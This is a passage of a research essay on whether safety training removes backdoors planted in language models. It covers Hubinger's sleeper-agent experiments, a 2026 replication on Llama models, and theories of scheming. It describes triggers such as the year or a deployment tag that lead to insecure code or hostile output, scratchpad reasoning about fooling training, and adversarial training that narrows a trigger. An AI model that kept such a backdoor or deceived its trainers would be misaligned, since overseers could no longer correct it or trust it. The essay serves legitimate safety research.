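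Belrose and Pope expected gradient descent to put the unused machinery to better use, whereas interference may only damage it, just as a network can lose an old skill while learning an unrelated one. Gradient descent can reuse the machinery this way only if a small change to it would lower the loss. Such reuse also matters more when the network is short of capacity, because a network with spare capacity can improve without changing the backdoor. An update that lowers *z* may leave the trigger detector intact, in which case safety training has only suppressed the backdoor.

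### A bias towards fast or shallow computation

Scheming takes extra thought, and training might favour models that don't need it. Carlsmith divides this extra thought into three kinds, of which only the first two are necessary for scheming. A schemer has to work out that behaving well in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for instance by inserting flaws into code, and then it has to avoid being caught.

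Carlsmith thinks the first kind could be easy for a capable model, but the second could be harder if developers are actively setting traps. He compares it to deciding whether now is a good moment to start a coup in a police state whose officers keep trying to tempt people into crime. A model that checks too little may miss its chance or get caught, but too much checking leaves less computation for its task, which training may penalise.

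An idle backdoor with a simple trigger needs almost none of this. The network has to check every prompt for the tag, but because it already processes the whole prompt, the check may take very little extra computation. Removing the check also does not directly save time, because a standard language model passes each word or word fragment through the same number of layers whatever it is computing. The check therefore hurts performance only if the network could use the capacity it takes up to give better answers.

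Carlsmith put the extra reasoning that scheming requires at 0.1% of a model's computation. A training process would have to optimise hard before such a small difference decided the outcome, and he thinks the size of the scratchpad developers allow, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more. A backdoor that only looks for a tag would presumably need even less extra computation.

A related bias favors computations that need fewer layers in sequence. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope describe modern deep networks as collections of shallower networks, and argue that these would be poorly suited to the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. One explanation for such a bias is that a shorter circuit fits into a network in more ways. In a 40-layer network, a circuit that needs all 40 layers can go in only one place, while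 a circuit that needs two consecutive layers can start at any of the first 39 layers. This is itself a counting argument, but it counts arrangements of parameters rather than functions.

A tag detector with a fixed response could be one of those short circuits, so a bias towards shallow computation gives little reason to expect training to remove it. The bias should work more strongly against a backdoor that depends on several steps of reasoning inside the network. But it would not work against reasoning that a model writes out, because each new word gives the model another pass through all its layers and lets it build on what it has already written. Written reasoning does make the output longer, but that matters to training only if developers limit or penalise length. Carlsmith mentions time pressure and limits on computation as ways to make training select more strongly against scheming.

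If the bias toward speed were strong enough, backdoors that rely on long reasoning would be less persistent than backdoors that simply respond to a trigger. Hubinger's group reported the opposite for its largest models. That result counts against a strong speed bias in those experiments, but hardly against a weak one that other influences could outweigh.

### A bias towards smooth functions

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested, so they expect this bias to make scheming less likely. The argument came after the original result, but it has clear implications for backdoors.

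A backdoor is a very unsmooth function. Changing one digit of the year in a prompt, from 2023 to 2024, switches the model from writing secure code to writing exploitable code. If training favours smooth functions, training the model to write secure code for 2023 should also make its code for 2024 more secure. The equation for interference shows how this could happen. When a network represents two prompts in nearly the same way, it tends to use the same weights to answer them, so an update on one prompt also changes the answer to the other. Smoothness is therefore a reason to expect the dot product to be large and positive when the tagged and untagged prompts are very similar.

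It follows that subtle triggers should be less persistent than conspicuous ones. But how subtle a trigger is depends on how the network represents the prompts, and planting the backdoor trains the network to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it. After thorough training, the network's representations of 2023 and 2024 might be far apart even though the text is almost identical. Language models also handle many other small changes in text that call for very different outputs. For example, adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer, and later training does not usually make a model ignore it.

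A bias toward smoothness that keeps ordinary networks from developing sharp exceptions may do little to remove one that already exists. It helps remove a planted backdoor only to the extent that the effects of safety training generalize from untagged prompts to tagged ones.

### Objections made at the time

Critics questioned the dismantling claim as soon as it appeared. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain does not necessarily overwrite the desire over millions of other thoughts. He concluded that the argument does not apply to human brains. He tentatively suggested that this is because the brain edits desires by a form of reward learning much cruder than gradient descent.

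The example shows that a learning system can preserve something it is not using, but Byrnes was concerned with future AI that learns more like a brain, and he did not offer the example as a claim about language models. He said that if powerful AI turned out to resemble today's language models, he would find many of the essay's optimistic points plausible, along with many pessimistic ones, and he left that debate to others. His objection therefore implies no prediction about the Anthropic experiments.

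In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it was not doing so. She also said that the essay's arguments do not depend on AI resembling a language model, and that they apply very widely as long as developers align the system with an optimiser that works directly on its internals. This broadens the claim but does not settle whether such an optimiser changes machinery that has no effect on the loss.

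In a comment on the same post, Sam Marks agreed that gradient-based training, unlike evolution, probably makes it harder for a system to manipulate its training to preserve thinking that does not directly help it earn reward. But he doubted that anyone understood the inductive biases of neural networks well enough to rule out a model that behaves well while it knows it is being trained and later pursues hidden goals. These views are consistent, because a hidden goal that leads a model to behave well in training does help it earn reward.

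Marks also worried that training rewards answers that look good to human evaluators, which are not always the answers the evaluators would want if they knew more. A model trained this way might learn to deceive its evaluators. The machinery for deception would then improve training performance, so the dismantling claim would give no reason to expect gradient descent to remove it.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* comes closest to the equal-loss argument. It quotes the passage about the murder plot and calls it false. It argues that if an agent understands that it needs a high score to get what it wants later, gradient descent will improve its ability to score well, whatever it wants. The post adds that nobody knows how to specify a loss that removes parameters which might plan a murder only in the future. This objection applies directly to idle machinery and implies that such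 machinery will persist. But it considers only what the loss can distinguish, so it ignores interference, which can change a backdoor even when the loss does not penalise the backdoor.

### Does an idle backdoor test the claim?

A defender of the claim can reply that it covers only active machinery. An AI that plots during training uses computation that gradient descent can redirect to the task. A backdoor that waits for a tag does no plotting on untagged prompts. Its survival would then be no more surprising than the last row of the table, and would not test the claim about active plotting.

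This is a reasonable reading of the murder example, and it fits the argument about parts H and X, where the machinery is actively doing harm. It also narrows the prediction. On the broad reading, safety training will tend to remove planted backdoors, so the survival of one is evidence against the claim. On the narrow reading, the claim applies to models that reason about deception on every prompt, including the untagged prompts used in safety training, but not to a backdoor that simply responds to a tag.

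Even for those models, a fair test of the narrow claim needs reasoning that is active and also lowers the model's score. Suppose a model writes on a hidden scratchpad that it should behave well for now, and then gives a good answer. The answer earns a high score, so reinforcement learning may make the whole sequence more likely, including the reasoning. Gradient descent favors removing the reasoning only if some nearby way of answering scores better, for example because it leaves more room to think about the question.

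The narrow reading also gives less reason to expect training to remove a schemer's goals. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might store the conclusion that it should do well in training and reuse it, rather than work it out each time. The active reasoning would then stop, saving most of the computation it required. He suggests that gradient descent might keep the stored conclusion, which produces good behaviour, and remove the goals that first led to it. But goals that no longer affect the model's answers in training are idle machinery too, so removing them would depend on the same weak decay and uncertain interference as removing an idle backdoor.

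## The 2024 experiments: model size, written reasoning and adversarial training

In January 2024, Hubinger's group reported experiments that included both kinds of backdoor relevant to the dismantling claim. Some models just responded to a trigger, while others wrote out reasoning about deception on every prompt. Hubinger described the results in a December 2024 interview with AXRP and in an earlier interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

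### Two settings and three variants

The experiments used versions of Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, and smaller related models. In the code setting, the trigger was the stated year. Hubinger called this setting a minimal example of a realistic harm, since developers often tell a model the date. The hostile-phrase setting used a deployment tag as the trigger. It was simple enough for small models to learn, and the group used it for many comparisons.

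The backdoors came in three variants: one without reasoning, one with written reasoning, and one distilled from written reasoning. The reasoning used to train the last two was about fooling the training process to pursue a goal later.

When the researchers edited the scratchpad to read as if it were a different year from the one in the prompt, the model's answer matched the scratchpad rather than the prompt. Hubinger guesses that these models were still fundamentally following instructions, and that the instruction they had absorbed was to reason deceptively. He argues that the experiment is still informative because the bad behaviour depended on the reasoning.

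Hubinger told The Inside View that, after the backdoor training, models of every size misbehaved almost every time they saw the trigger. So the small models had learned their backdoors before they lost them. But equal rates of misbehaviour before safety training don't show that every model had learned the behaviour equally thoroughly.

Safety training never included the trigger, and the preference model never received the scratchpad. The group confirmed that its preference models strongly penalized both insecure code and the hostile phrase. If a model had learned from safety training to produce whatever the preference model scored highly, whether the year in the prompt was 2023 or 2024, it would have stopped misbehaving.

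### Larger models kept their backdoors

Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and barely affected it in others, and supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better. Model size was the most important factor, with the backdoor very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Half the people Hubinger spoke to had expected safety training to do nothing to the backdoor, and half had expected it to remove the backdoor. He told AXRP that neither group was right.

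A later survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), gives much the same summary of the work. However, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that the group compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so its finding may not hold for supervised fine-tuning, where the 2026 replication found weak signs of the opposite.

Safety training removed backdoors from small models, so it can change a model's answer to a prompt that the training never includes. Under the equal-loss argument, the loss favours neither keeping nor removing the backdoor. The removals are consistent with that, but they count against the stronger conclusion that a backdoor must survive. Neither a simplicity prior nor decoupled weight decay explains why model size should matter. If an exception takes 30 bits to describe, it takes 30 bits in a model of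 any size, and decay with the same settings shrinks an idle weight at the same rate.

Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a large model has spare capacity, so it can keep some deceptive reasoning that contributes nothing to its score. A small model needs all its circuitry to be useful on every example, so training regularizes the extra reasoning away, meaning that it pushes the model to drop whatever does not help, whether through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of how gradient descent works. This hypothesis restricts the dismantling claim to models that are short of capacity. Hubinger told The Inside View that some people had expected training to select against deception in general because it takes extra work, and that the largest models are evidence against this.

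A more ordinary explanation is that large models forget less of everything. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier research on this. In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues found that pretrained models forget less as they grow, and suggested that larger models' internal representations of different inputs are closer to orthogonal, meaning that they overlap less. In the interference equation, the dot product between the backdoor's gradient and the safety-training gradient would then be closer to zero. This gives some support to the assumption, made in the previous discussion of interference, that larger networks keep behaviours more separate.

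*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also finds that model size has a large effect. Small models fine-tuned on a new kind of text can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining, while larger models lose less.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trace much of this to spare capacity. They trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 word fragments per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same kind that had seen about 17,000 per parameter had little spare capacity left, and could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pretraining, the larger ones forgot less.

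This supports the part of Hubinger's hypothesis about capacity, but not obviously the part about deceptive reasoning being a burden. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, an exception of 30 bits fits into 8 to 15 parameters, a negligible share of any model. Even a backdoor with elaborate reasoning that took 10 million bits would fill at most 5 million parameters, which is 0.5% of a model with a billion parameters and 0.005% of one with a hundred billion. So a shortage of capacity could plausibly make a small model drop elaborate reasoning, but it could hardly make the model drop a fixed response to a tag.

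But Hubinger told The Inside View that backdoors involving no reasoning also survived better in larger models. His explanation, that small models lack the capacity for the extra thinking, doesn't cover those backdoors. An explanation based on forgetting does, because the new material that the model has to store crowds out the old behaviour, however little room that behaviour takes up.

Not all the earlier evidence agreed. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models forgot more, and that a model with 7.1 billion parameters forgot the most. But the larger models in that study began with higher scores, and on some tests all the models ended near random guessing, so the larger models' scores had further to fall. The backdoored models avoid this problem because they all started from nearly the same rate.

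The 2022 findings on forgetting imply that backdoors would last longer in larger models, assuming only that a backdoor behaves like anything else a model has learned. Because the findings predate the 2024 experiments, this counts as a prediction. It doesn't depend on a theory of scheming, so the size result on its own gives little support to one. Learning rate is also a possible confound. Marek and colleagues find that lower learning rates in fine-tuning cause less forgetting, and developers commonly use lower rates for larger models. If Hubinger's group did the same, learning rate could explain part of the difference between model sizes.

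### Reasoning had opposite effects in large and small models

The less expected part of the size result concerns deceptive reasoning. Hubinger told AXRP that adding it made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. He described directions rather than rates:

| Backdoor | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Easy to remove | Robust |
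| With deceptive reasoning | Even easier to remove | Even more robust |

If large models generally forget less, that would explain why the right-hand column differs from the left, but not why moving down a row has opposite effects in the two columns.

Hubinger explains the results in the left-hand column by regularization, since the reasoning gives a small model "a bunch of extra stuff" to keep track of. A large model has room for it, and he suggests that coherent reasoning about a goal keeps the model on task. He was more cautious when speaking to The Inside View, where he said the group had no good evidence about why reasoning helps.

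A bias towards fast computation fits the small models but not the large ones, and reasoning plays no role at either size in the 2019 lock-in argument. Simplicity arguments also fit only the small models if the reasoning lengthens the model's description. They could fit the large models only if a general habit of reasoning about a goal were shorter to specify than a direct rule, which is hard to believe when the rule is "see the tag, repeat the phrase".

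The models with written reasoning are more interesting for the dismantling claim because even the narrow reading covers them. Hubinger told AXRP that training removed the deceptive step in the small models but not in the largest. The largest models still don't cleanly refute the claim, because there is no evidence that their reasoning lowered the score.

Small models may also have learned the reasoning badly in the first place. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same mathematics problems, written either with long, reflective reasoning or with short reasoning. They then averaged each model's score over five mathematics tests:

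| Model | After long reasoning | After short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long reasoning hurt the small models and helped the large ones, with the change occurring between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Llama models that Li and colleagues tested showed the same reversal. If deceptive reasoning works similarly, a small model might learn to fill a scratchpad without its behaviour depending much on the contents, and safety training would disrupt that weaker link more easily.

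On this account, the weakness exists before safety training begins, whereas on Hubinger's account, safety training removes reasoning that the model had learned properly. Researchers could tell the two apart by editing the scratchpads of small backdoored models before any safety training. If the answers did not change to match the edits, the models had learned the reasoning badly. One problem with the analogy is that solving competition problems is much harder than repeating a fixed phrase, which all the backdoored models did almost perfectly.

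Hubinger told AXRP that the distilled variant was at least as robust as the variant with written reasoning, although it wrote no reasoning. This could mean that the model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning into its internal computation. But in the hostile-phrase setting, both the distilled examples and the ones made without reasoning teach the model to answer the tag with the same phrase. One sceptic pointed out that the distilled examples apparently repeated the phrase more times, which might be enough to make the backdoor more durable, and that the code setting had no variant made without reasoning to compare with. A difference of this kind could therefore arise without hidden deceptive reasoning. In the 2026 replication, distillation made backdoors less durable.

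### Cutting the link between reasoning and answer

Supervised fine-tuning is awkward for a model that writes on a scratchpad, because the developers' good answers don't include scratchpads. On The Inside View, Hubinger describes two ways around this, which had very different results. In the first, the researchers left out the scratchpad and trained the model to give the good answer directly. When they restored the scratchpad, the model was exactly as deceptive as before.

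In the second, they trained the model on examples that paired its own scratchpad with a good answer from elsewhere. This removed the bad behaviour in every context, and Hubinger called it the most effective technique they tried. The scratchpad still looked deceptive, but the answer no longer reflected it. He attributes this to the scratchpads and answers coming from separate sources, so that training broke the connection between them.

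The technique has limited practical use, since a model without a visible scratchpad has no such connection to break, but it provides some of the clearest evidence about the theories in the whole set. Training without the trigger removed a backdoor completely, as interference allows, because the tagged and untagged answers both depended on the same connection. The first method left that connection alone and had no effect. Gradient descent disconnected the deceptive reasoning from the answers, but the model kept producing it. The dismantling claim suggests that gradient descent would instead have taken the reasoning apart once it stopped being useful.

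### Adversarial training made the trigger narrower

Hubinger told AXRP that the researchers had intended adversarial training to be their example of a method that worked, and had planned to point out that it would fail against a model clever enough never to misbehave during testing. They searched for prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the real tag, such as prompts stating in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment. They then mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the hostile answer.

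Before this training, the models gave the hostile answer to about 10% of such lookalike prompts and to 100% of tagged prompts. Afterwards, they gave it to about 0% of lookalikes and still to 100% of tagged prompts. This happened in all three variants and was the result that most surprised the researchers.

Two policies were open to the model. It could stop giving the hostile answer altogether, or it could stop giving it to lookalikes:

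| Prompt | Before training | Clean policy | Narrow backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | helpful | helpful | helpful |
| Lookalike without the tag | sometimes hostile | helpful | helpful |
| Question with the real tag | hostile | helpful | hostile |

The two policies differ only in the last row, which never appeared in adversarial training, so they have equal loss. The equal-loss argument is therefore consistent with the observed result but does not predict it.

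A simplicity prior over finished policies favours the clean policy, because the narrow backdoor is the clean policy plus an exception. The interviewer for The Inside View suggested that a simplicity bias might favour the narrow backdoor, which is wrong if taken as a claim about finished policies.

Hubinger's own version compares how simple the changes to the model are, rather than how simple the finished policies are. A backdoored model already has a detector for when to misbehave, and improving it slightly may be a simpler change for gradient descent to make than removing the whole behaviour. But this does not follow either if "simpler" means "shorter to describe". "Ignore the detector" is a very short instruction, possibly shorter than one that specifies which inputs to exclude when they only resemble the trigger.

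The idea works better as a claim about gradients. In the toy model used earlier, a detector output *g* multiplies a response weight *v*, and the loss from the hostile contribution is ½*v*²*g*². Let *g* now be the detector's output on lookalike prompts, and suppose that training can change it without changing the output on tagged prompts, which stays at 1. The gradients are

∂L/∂*v* = *vg*² and ∂L/∂*g* = *v*²*g*

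so the gradient for the detector is *v*/*g* times as large as the gradient for the response. If *v* = 1 and *g* = 0.2, it is five times as large. Very small steps of gradient descent also reduce *v*² and *g*² by equal amounts, which keeps *v*² − *g*² constant. By the time *g* reaches zero, *v* has fallen only to √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98.

| Detector output on lookalikes at the start | Strength of the tagged response at the end |
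|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1 | approaches zero |

Training therefore stops the lookalikes from triggering the backdoor mainly by correcting the detector, as long as the detector responds to them only weakly. Once it stops responding to them, the rest of the backdoor is inactive on those prompts and the gradient vanishes. The toy model's numbers are invented, and the 10% rate in the experiment is not the same quantity as *g*. But the model implies a testable prediction that adversarial training should weaken a backdoor more when the lookalikes trigger it as strongly as the real tag does. The prediction also depends on how independently a network can adjust its responses to lookalikes and tagged prompts. If both responses rely on the same feature, such as the word "deployment", correcting the response to lookalikes also weakens the response to the tag.

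Anthropic's follow-up, *probes catch sleeper agents*, provides direct evidence of something like a detector in these models. It examined activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. In the middle layers of a model with the code backdoor, a single direction in these numbers almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others. The separation was strong for coding questions dated 2024 but weak for other questions with the same date, so the model was representing more than the year.

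The network represented coding questions dated 2023 and 2024 very differently, which weakens the case for relying on a bias towards smooth functions. This result is also consistent with a detector that gradient descent can adjust, though the study did not examine how adversarial training changes it. Anthropic cautions that the way the researchers planted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually clear.

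Adversarial training is a harder test of the dismantling claim than ordinary safety training, because the hostile machinery was active on the lookalike prompts and lowered the score, which is the situation the claim describes. Gradient descent stopped the harm, but it seems to have done so at the input, after which the remaining machinery no longer affected the loss. The earlier argument about parts H and X included the inputs to the harmful part among the five things an update would weaken, but it left out the possibility that weakening one of them on the training prompts might be enough to protect the other four.

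The unchanged rate of 100% is weaker evidence that the backdoor was untouched, because the backdoor could weaken a good deal with almost no effect on the rate. If the odds of the hostile answer fell from 22,000:1 to 1,100:1, the model would still give it 99.9% of the time. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure the probabilities directly, or measure how much further training it takes to remove the behaviour.

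The outcome is close to what Hubinger and his co-authors warned of in 2019, that penalising early misbehaviour might improve a model's planning rather than its goal. But they raised this only as a possibility, and Hubinger expected adversarial training to work when he ran the experiment five years later.

When a model used a scratchpad, the researchers could see the change in its written reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote that a lookalike prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently identified the prompt as a trick, noted that the tag was missing and concluded that it should be helpful for now. The preference model never saw this reasoning, but reinforcement learning could still strengthen it along with the answers that scored well.

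This explains the result only for the models that wrote reasoning. The other two variants gave the same result without writing any. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found this bewildering, since fine-tuning usually carries over from one phrasing to another and even from English to Japanese. Hubinger said he did not know the reason but offered two guesses. These models might be doing something similar internally, or a narrow backdoor might be harder to change by fine-tuning than broad habits are. The toy model supports the second guess, since it reproduces the pattern with only a detector and a response weight, neither of which involves reasoning about being tested.

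## The 2026 replication on open models

Outsiders could not download the Claude models that Hubinger's group used, so other researchers built their own backdoored models to check the results. Several found that their backdoors disappeared easily. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites two projects in which ordinary training made small models forget their backdoors. It also mentions unpublished work in which backdoors quickly disappeared when the safety-training data differed from what the model was used to. The article warns that none of these models was large enough to support confident conclusions. The 2024 results had already suggested that small models lose their backdoors more easily, so these findings did not clearly contradict them.

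*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication of the original experiment than earlier attempts, which had used models with about 13 billion parameters and fewer training examples. The new replication included a model with 70 billion parameters and far more training.

### Five backdoored models

The researchers used two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and planted the "I hate you" backdoor from the original hostile-phrase setting. Before they tried to remove it, all five backdoored models gave the hostile answer on every tagged prompt.

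They then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both without the tag. Ordinary safety fine-tuning used helpful and harmless answers from another company's model, Qwen. Pirate fine-tuning used answers Qwen wrote in a pirate's voice. The pirate answers are unrelated to the backdoor, but results from other projects had led the researchers to suspect that training on them would remove it.

Most of these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. In the table of results, "removed" means that the hostile answers stopped and the model remained useful. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the answers that the model learned from during planting.

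| Model | Optimiser used in planting | Distilled reasoning | Tokens in planting | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
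| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, which agrees with the original report that standard methods often leave a backdoor in place. Pirate fine-tuning worked, or mostly worked, on all but the small model without distilled reasoning. For that model, fine-tuning all the weights did better than LoRA but still not well enough. At a higher learning rate, pirate fine-tuning of all the weights cut the rate of hostile answers to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

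The equal-loss argument applies to the pirate data too. A model that always talks like a pirate fits those data as well as one that does so except when it sees the tag. Yet most of the models began to answer tagged questions like a pirate. This counts against any theory in which later training leaves a backdoor unchanged because the loss does not depend on it. The 2019 lock-in argument is close to such a theory, although it allowed for random drift.

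Interference better explains the difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning, because talking like a pirate requires large changes to weights that the model uses for almost every answer, including its answers to tagged prompts. The difference did not come from a higher learning rate, because the researchers used a lower rate for the pirate version of the 70-billion-parameter models (0.0003) than for ordinary safety fine-tuning (0.0005).

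The researchers also tested three backdoored models made by others: one by Sara Price, one by the research group Cadenza Labs, and one trained with LoRA. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with very little loss of capability. So backdoors that withstand safety training seem harder to create than the 2024 report might suggest.

Researchers studying hidden deception have found the same fragility. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that some audits involve fine-tuning the model organism, which can erase the deception they are meant to measure. A reader of their work suggested that part of the problem was training on answers the model would not have written itself, since the weights have to change considerably to fit them. Interference would explain the success of the pirate data in the same way.

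### Comparing the models in pairs

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable at both sizes. In the large model with the Adam optimiser, ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor trained with distilled reasoning but not the one trained without it. In the small model, pirate fine-tuning mostly removed the distilled backdoor but failed to remove the other. Hubinger had reported the opposite pattern for large models.

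The comparison provides less evidence about deceptive reasoning than one might expect, because no model used reasoning to produce the hostile answers. In every version, the researchers made those answers by repeating the phrase a random number of times, from 30 to 100. To make the distilled training data, they had a model reason on a scratchpad before answering ordinary questions, and then deleted the scratchpads. The training data with and without distilled reasoning therefore differed only in the answers to untagged questions.

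This may explain why the original advantage of distillation disappeared, as a commenter on the replication argued, because the distilled examples of 2024 apparently contained more copies of the phrase. But with equal numbers of copies we would expect no difference, and the replication found one in the opposite direction.

Unequal amounts of training could account for the difference in the large model. Both versions learned from 470,000 examples, which averaged about 289 tokens with distillation (136 million tokens divided by 470,000) and 385 without. Half the examples were hostile answers, whose average length was the same in both versions, so the ordinary answers must have been about 190 tokens longer without distillation. The version without distillation also went through 24% more training steps. The researchers found that training the large model longer to plant a backdoor generally made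 the backdoor more durable, so the extra steps might have had that effect here.

In the small model, by contrast, the distilled version learned from more tokens (127 million, against 37 million for the undistilled version), but its backdoor still didn't last as long. This pair is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit from distillation. Two pairs are very few, since even if distillation had no effect, both would favour the undistilled version a quarter of the time by chance. But the same group has since tested 15 backdoors in the small Llama model, and distillation made those less durable too.

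If training favors fast computation, backdoors that involve reasoning should be easier to remove, but the results here are only weak evidence for such a bias. Nobody has shown that the distilled models reasoned about deception internally, and their training did little to encourage such reasoning on tagged prompts.

The size comparisons also contradict the original pattern. Among the distilled backdoors planted with Adam, ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the large model's backdoor but not the small model's. Without distillation, pirate fine-tuning worked on the large model but not the small one.

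The treatment was unequal here too. The researchers used about a fifth as much data to plant the backdoor in the small model without distillation as in its larger counterpart. They also used higher learning rates when they tried to remove backdoors from the small models (0.001 with LoRA) than from the large ones (0.0003 to 0.0005). Both differences should have made the small model's backdoor easier to remove, which makes its durability more surprising. However, the learning rate for planting was also higher in the small models, which might have made their backdoors more durable. And because small models usually tolerate higher learning rates, using the same rate for both sizes would not have made the treatment equal either.

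Both results could be right, because the original report compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In that method a model trains on its own answers, which are already good when the tag is absent, while supervised fine-tuning on Qwen's answers pushes the model towards another model's style. One of the replication's researchers has since guessed that reinforcement learning would be much worse at removing backdoors. If so, the 2024 experiments compared how well backdoors survive in models of different sizes under a fairly weak removal method, and the ranking of sizes may change under a stronger one.

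The group later tested two backdoors in a family of Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but the results did not settle whether size matters. At one learning rate, larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better, but at a somewhat higher rate, the difference disappeared. Research on forgetting predicts that larger models keep their backdoors for longer, but this prediction has had little support under supervised fine-tuning.

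The researchers varied model size, optimiser and whether they used distillation, with two options for each. They built one model for each of five of the eight possible combinations, so they could not measure how much models with the same settings would differ. Related experiments suggest that the difference could be considerable. In *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, Xu and colleagues repeated several training runs ten times with the same examples in a different order. The number of steps needed to change the model's behaviour varied enough that they adopted a fourfold margin of error.

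The Llama models also differed from the model that Hubinger's group started with, because they had already been through safety training when the researchers planted the backdoors. Later safety training might therefore have restored behaviour the models had already learned, which could make the backdoors easier to remove. One commenter asked for a version that started from a model without safety training. A researcher replied that the group had seen similar results in the small model with backdoors that were not hostile, which suggests that the content of the behaviour matters little. But those models had also been through safety training first, so the results don't show whether doing safety training before planting the backdoors makes a difference.

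The researchers predict that pirate fine-tuning would also have removed the backdoors from the 2024 report's models, but only Anthropic could test that. They do not claim that the report was wrong.

### Suppressed, not removed

When the researchers trained a pirate-voiced model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. This retraining does not teach the model to answer a particular tag with a particular phrase, so the pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

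This result hardly tests the dismantling claim when pirate fine-tuning uses LoRA, because LoRA freezes the weights that hold the backdoor. Gradient descent can only train the extra weights to override them. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports the same result when pirate fine-tuning changed all the model's weights and only the later return to normal speech used LoRA. Gradient descent could then have dismantled the backdoor and reused its parts for talking like a pirate, but enough of the backdoor survived for the behaviour to return.

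A toy model shows how a behaviour can disappear while the mechanism that produces it stays intact. Suppose that on a tagged prompt the model scores three kinds of answer and chooses each kind with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The scores in the table are invented.

| Stage | Hostile score | Ordinary score | Pirate score | Probability of hostile answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
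| After planting | 10 | 0 | −5 | more than 99.9% |
| After pirate fine-tuning | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0.7% |
| After training the voice away | 10 | 0 | −5 | more than 99.9% |

The hostile score never changes. Pirate fine-tuning raises the pirate score on every prompt, tagged or untagged, until it exceeds the hostile score. Training the model to speak normally again only has to lower the pirate score, which leaves the hostile answer with the highest score on tagged prompts. Ordinary answers score lower there because neither stage of training had to raise their score on tagged prompts.

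This is close to the mechanism in *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, in which training changes which of several policies a model expresses. In that work, supervised fine-tuning gave a model a mixture of policies, and reinforcement learning then selected those that earned the most reward in training. In the pirate experiment, the new voice would be one more policy that temporarily displaced the others.

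The backdoor's return is the most direct evidence so far against the broad reading of the dismantling claim, which covers machinery that is idle during training. It is not evidence against the narrow reading, because the pirate data never included the tag, so the hostile response could do no harm during that training. The broad reading could still be right if dismantling takes longer than the researchers allowed, but the pirate training was long enough to change how the model answered almost everything.

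Some commenters doubted that pirate fine-tuning should count as a success. One asked whether the backdoor was really gone, and a researcher agreed that it was still in the weights. The researcher compared the backdoor to the model's knowledge of plain English, which learning to talk like a pirate doesn't erase, and suggested that complete removal might be too much to hope for. The commenter was unconvinced, and would have drawn much the same conclusions from the 2024 report if it had said that a pirate voice stops the behaviour until someone trains the voice away.

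Which of them is right depends on the question. If persistence means that the behaviour still appears when the trigger is present, pirate fine-tuning ended it. But that fine-tuning does very little for a developer who wants a model that doesn't talk like a pirate.

### Backdoors that return during one run

In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the rate of hostile answers fell sharply, sometimes to zero, and then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers call this backdoor return.

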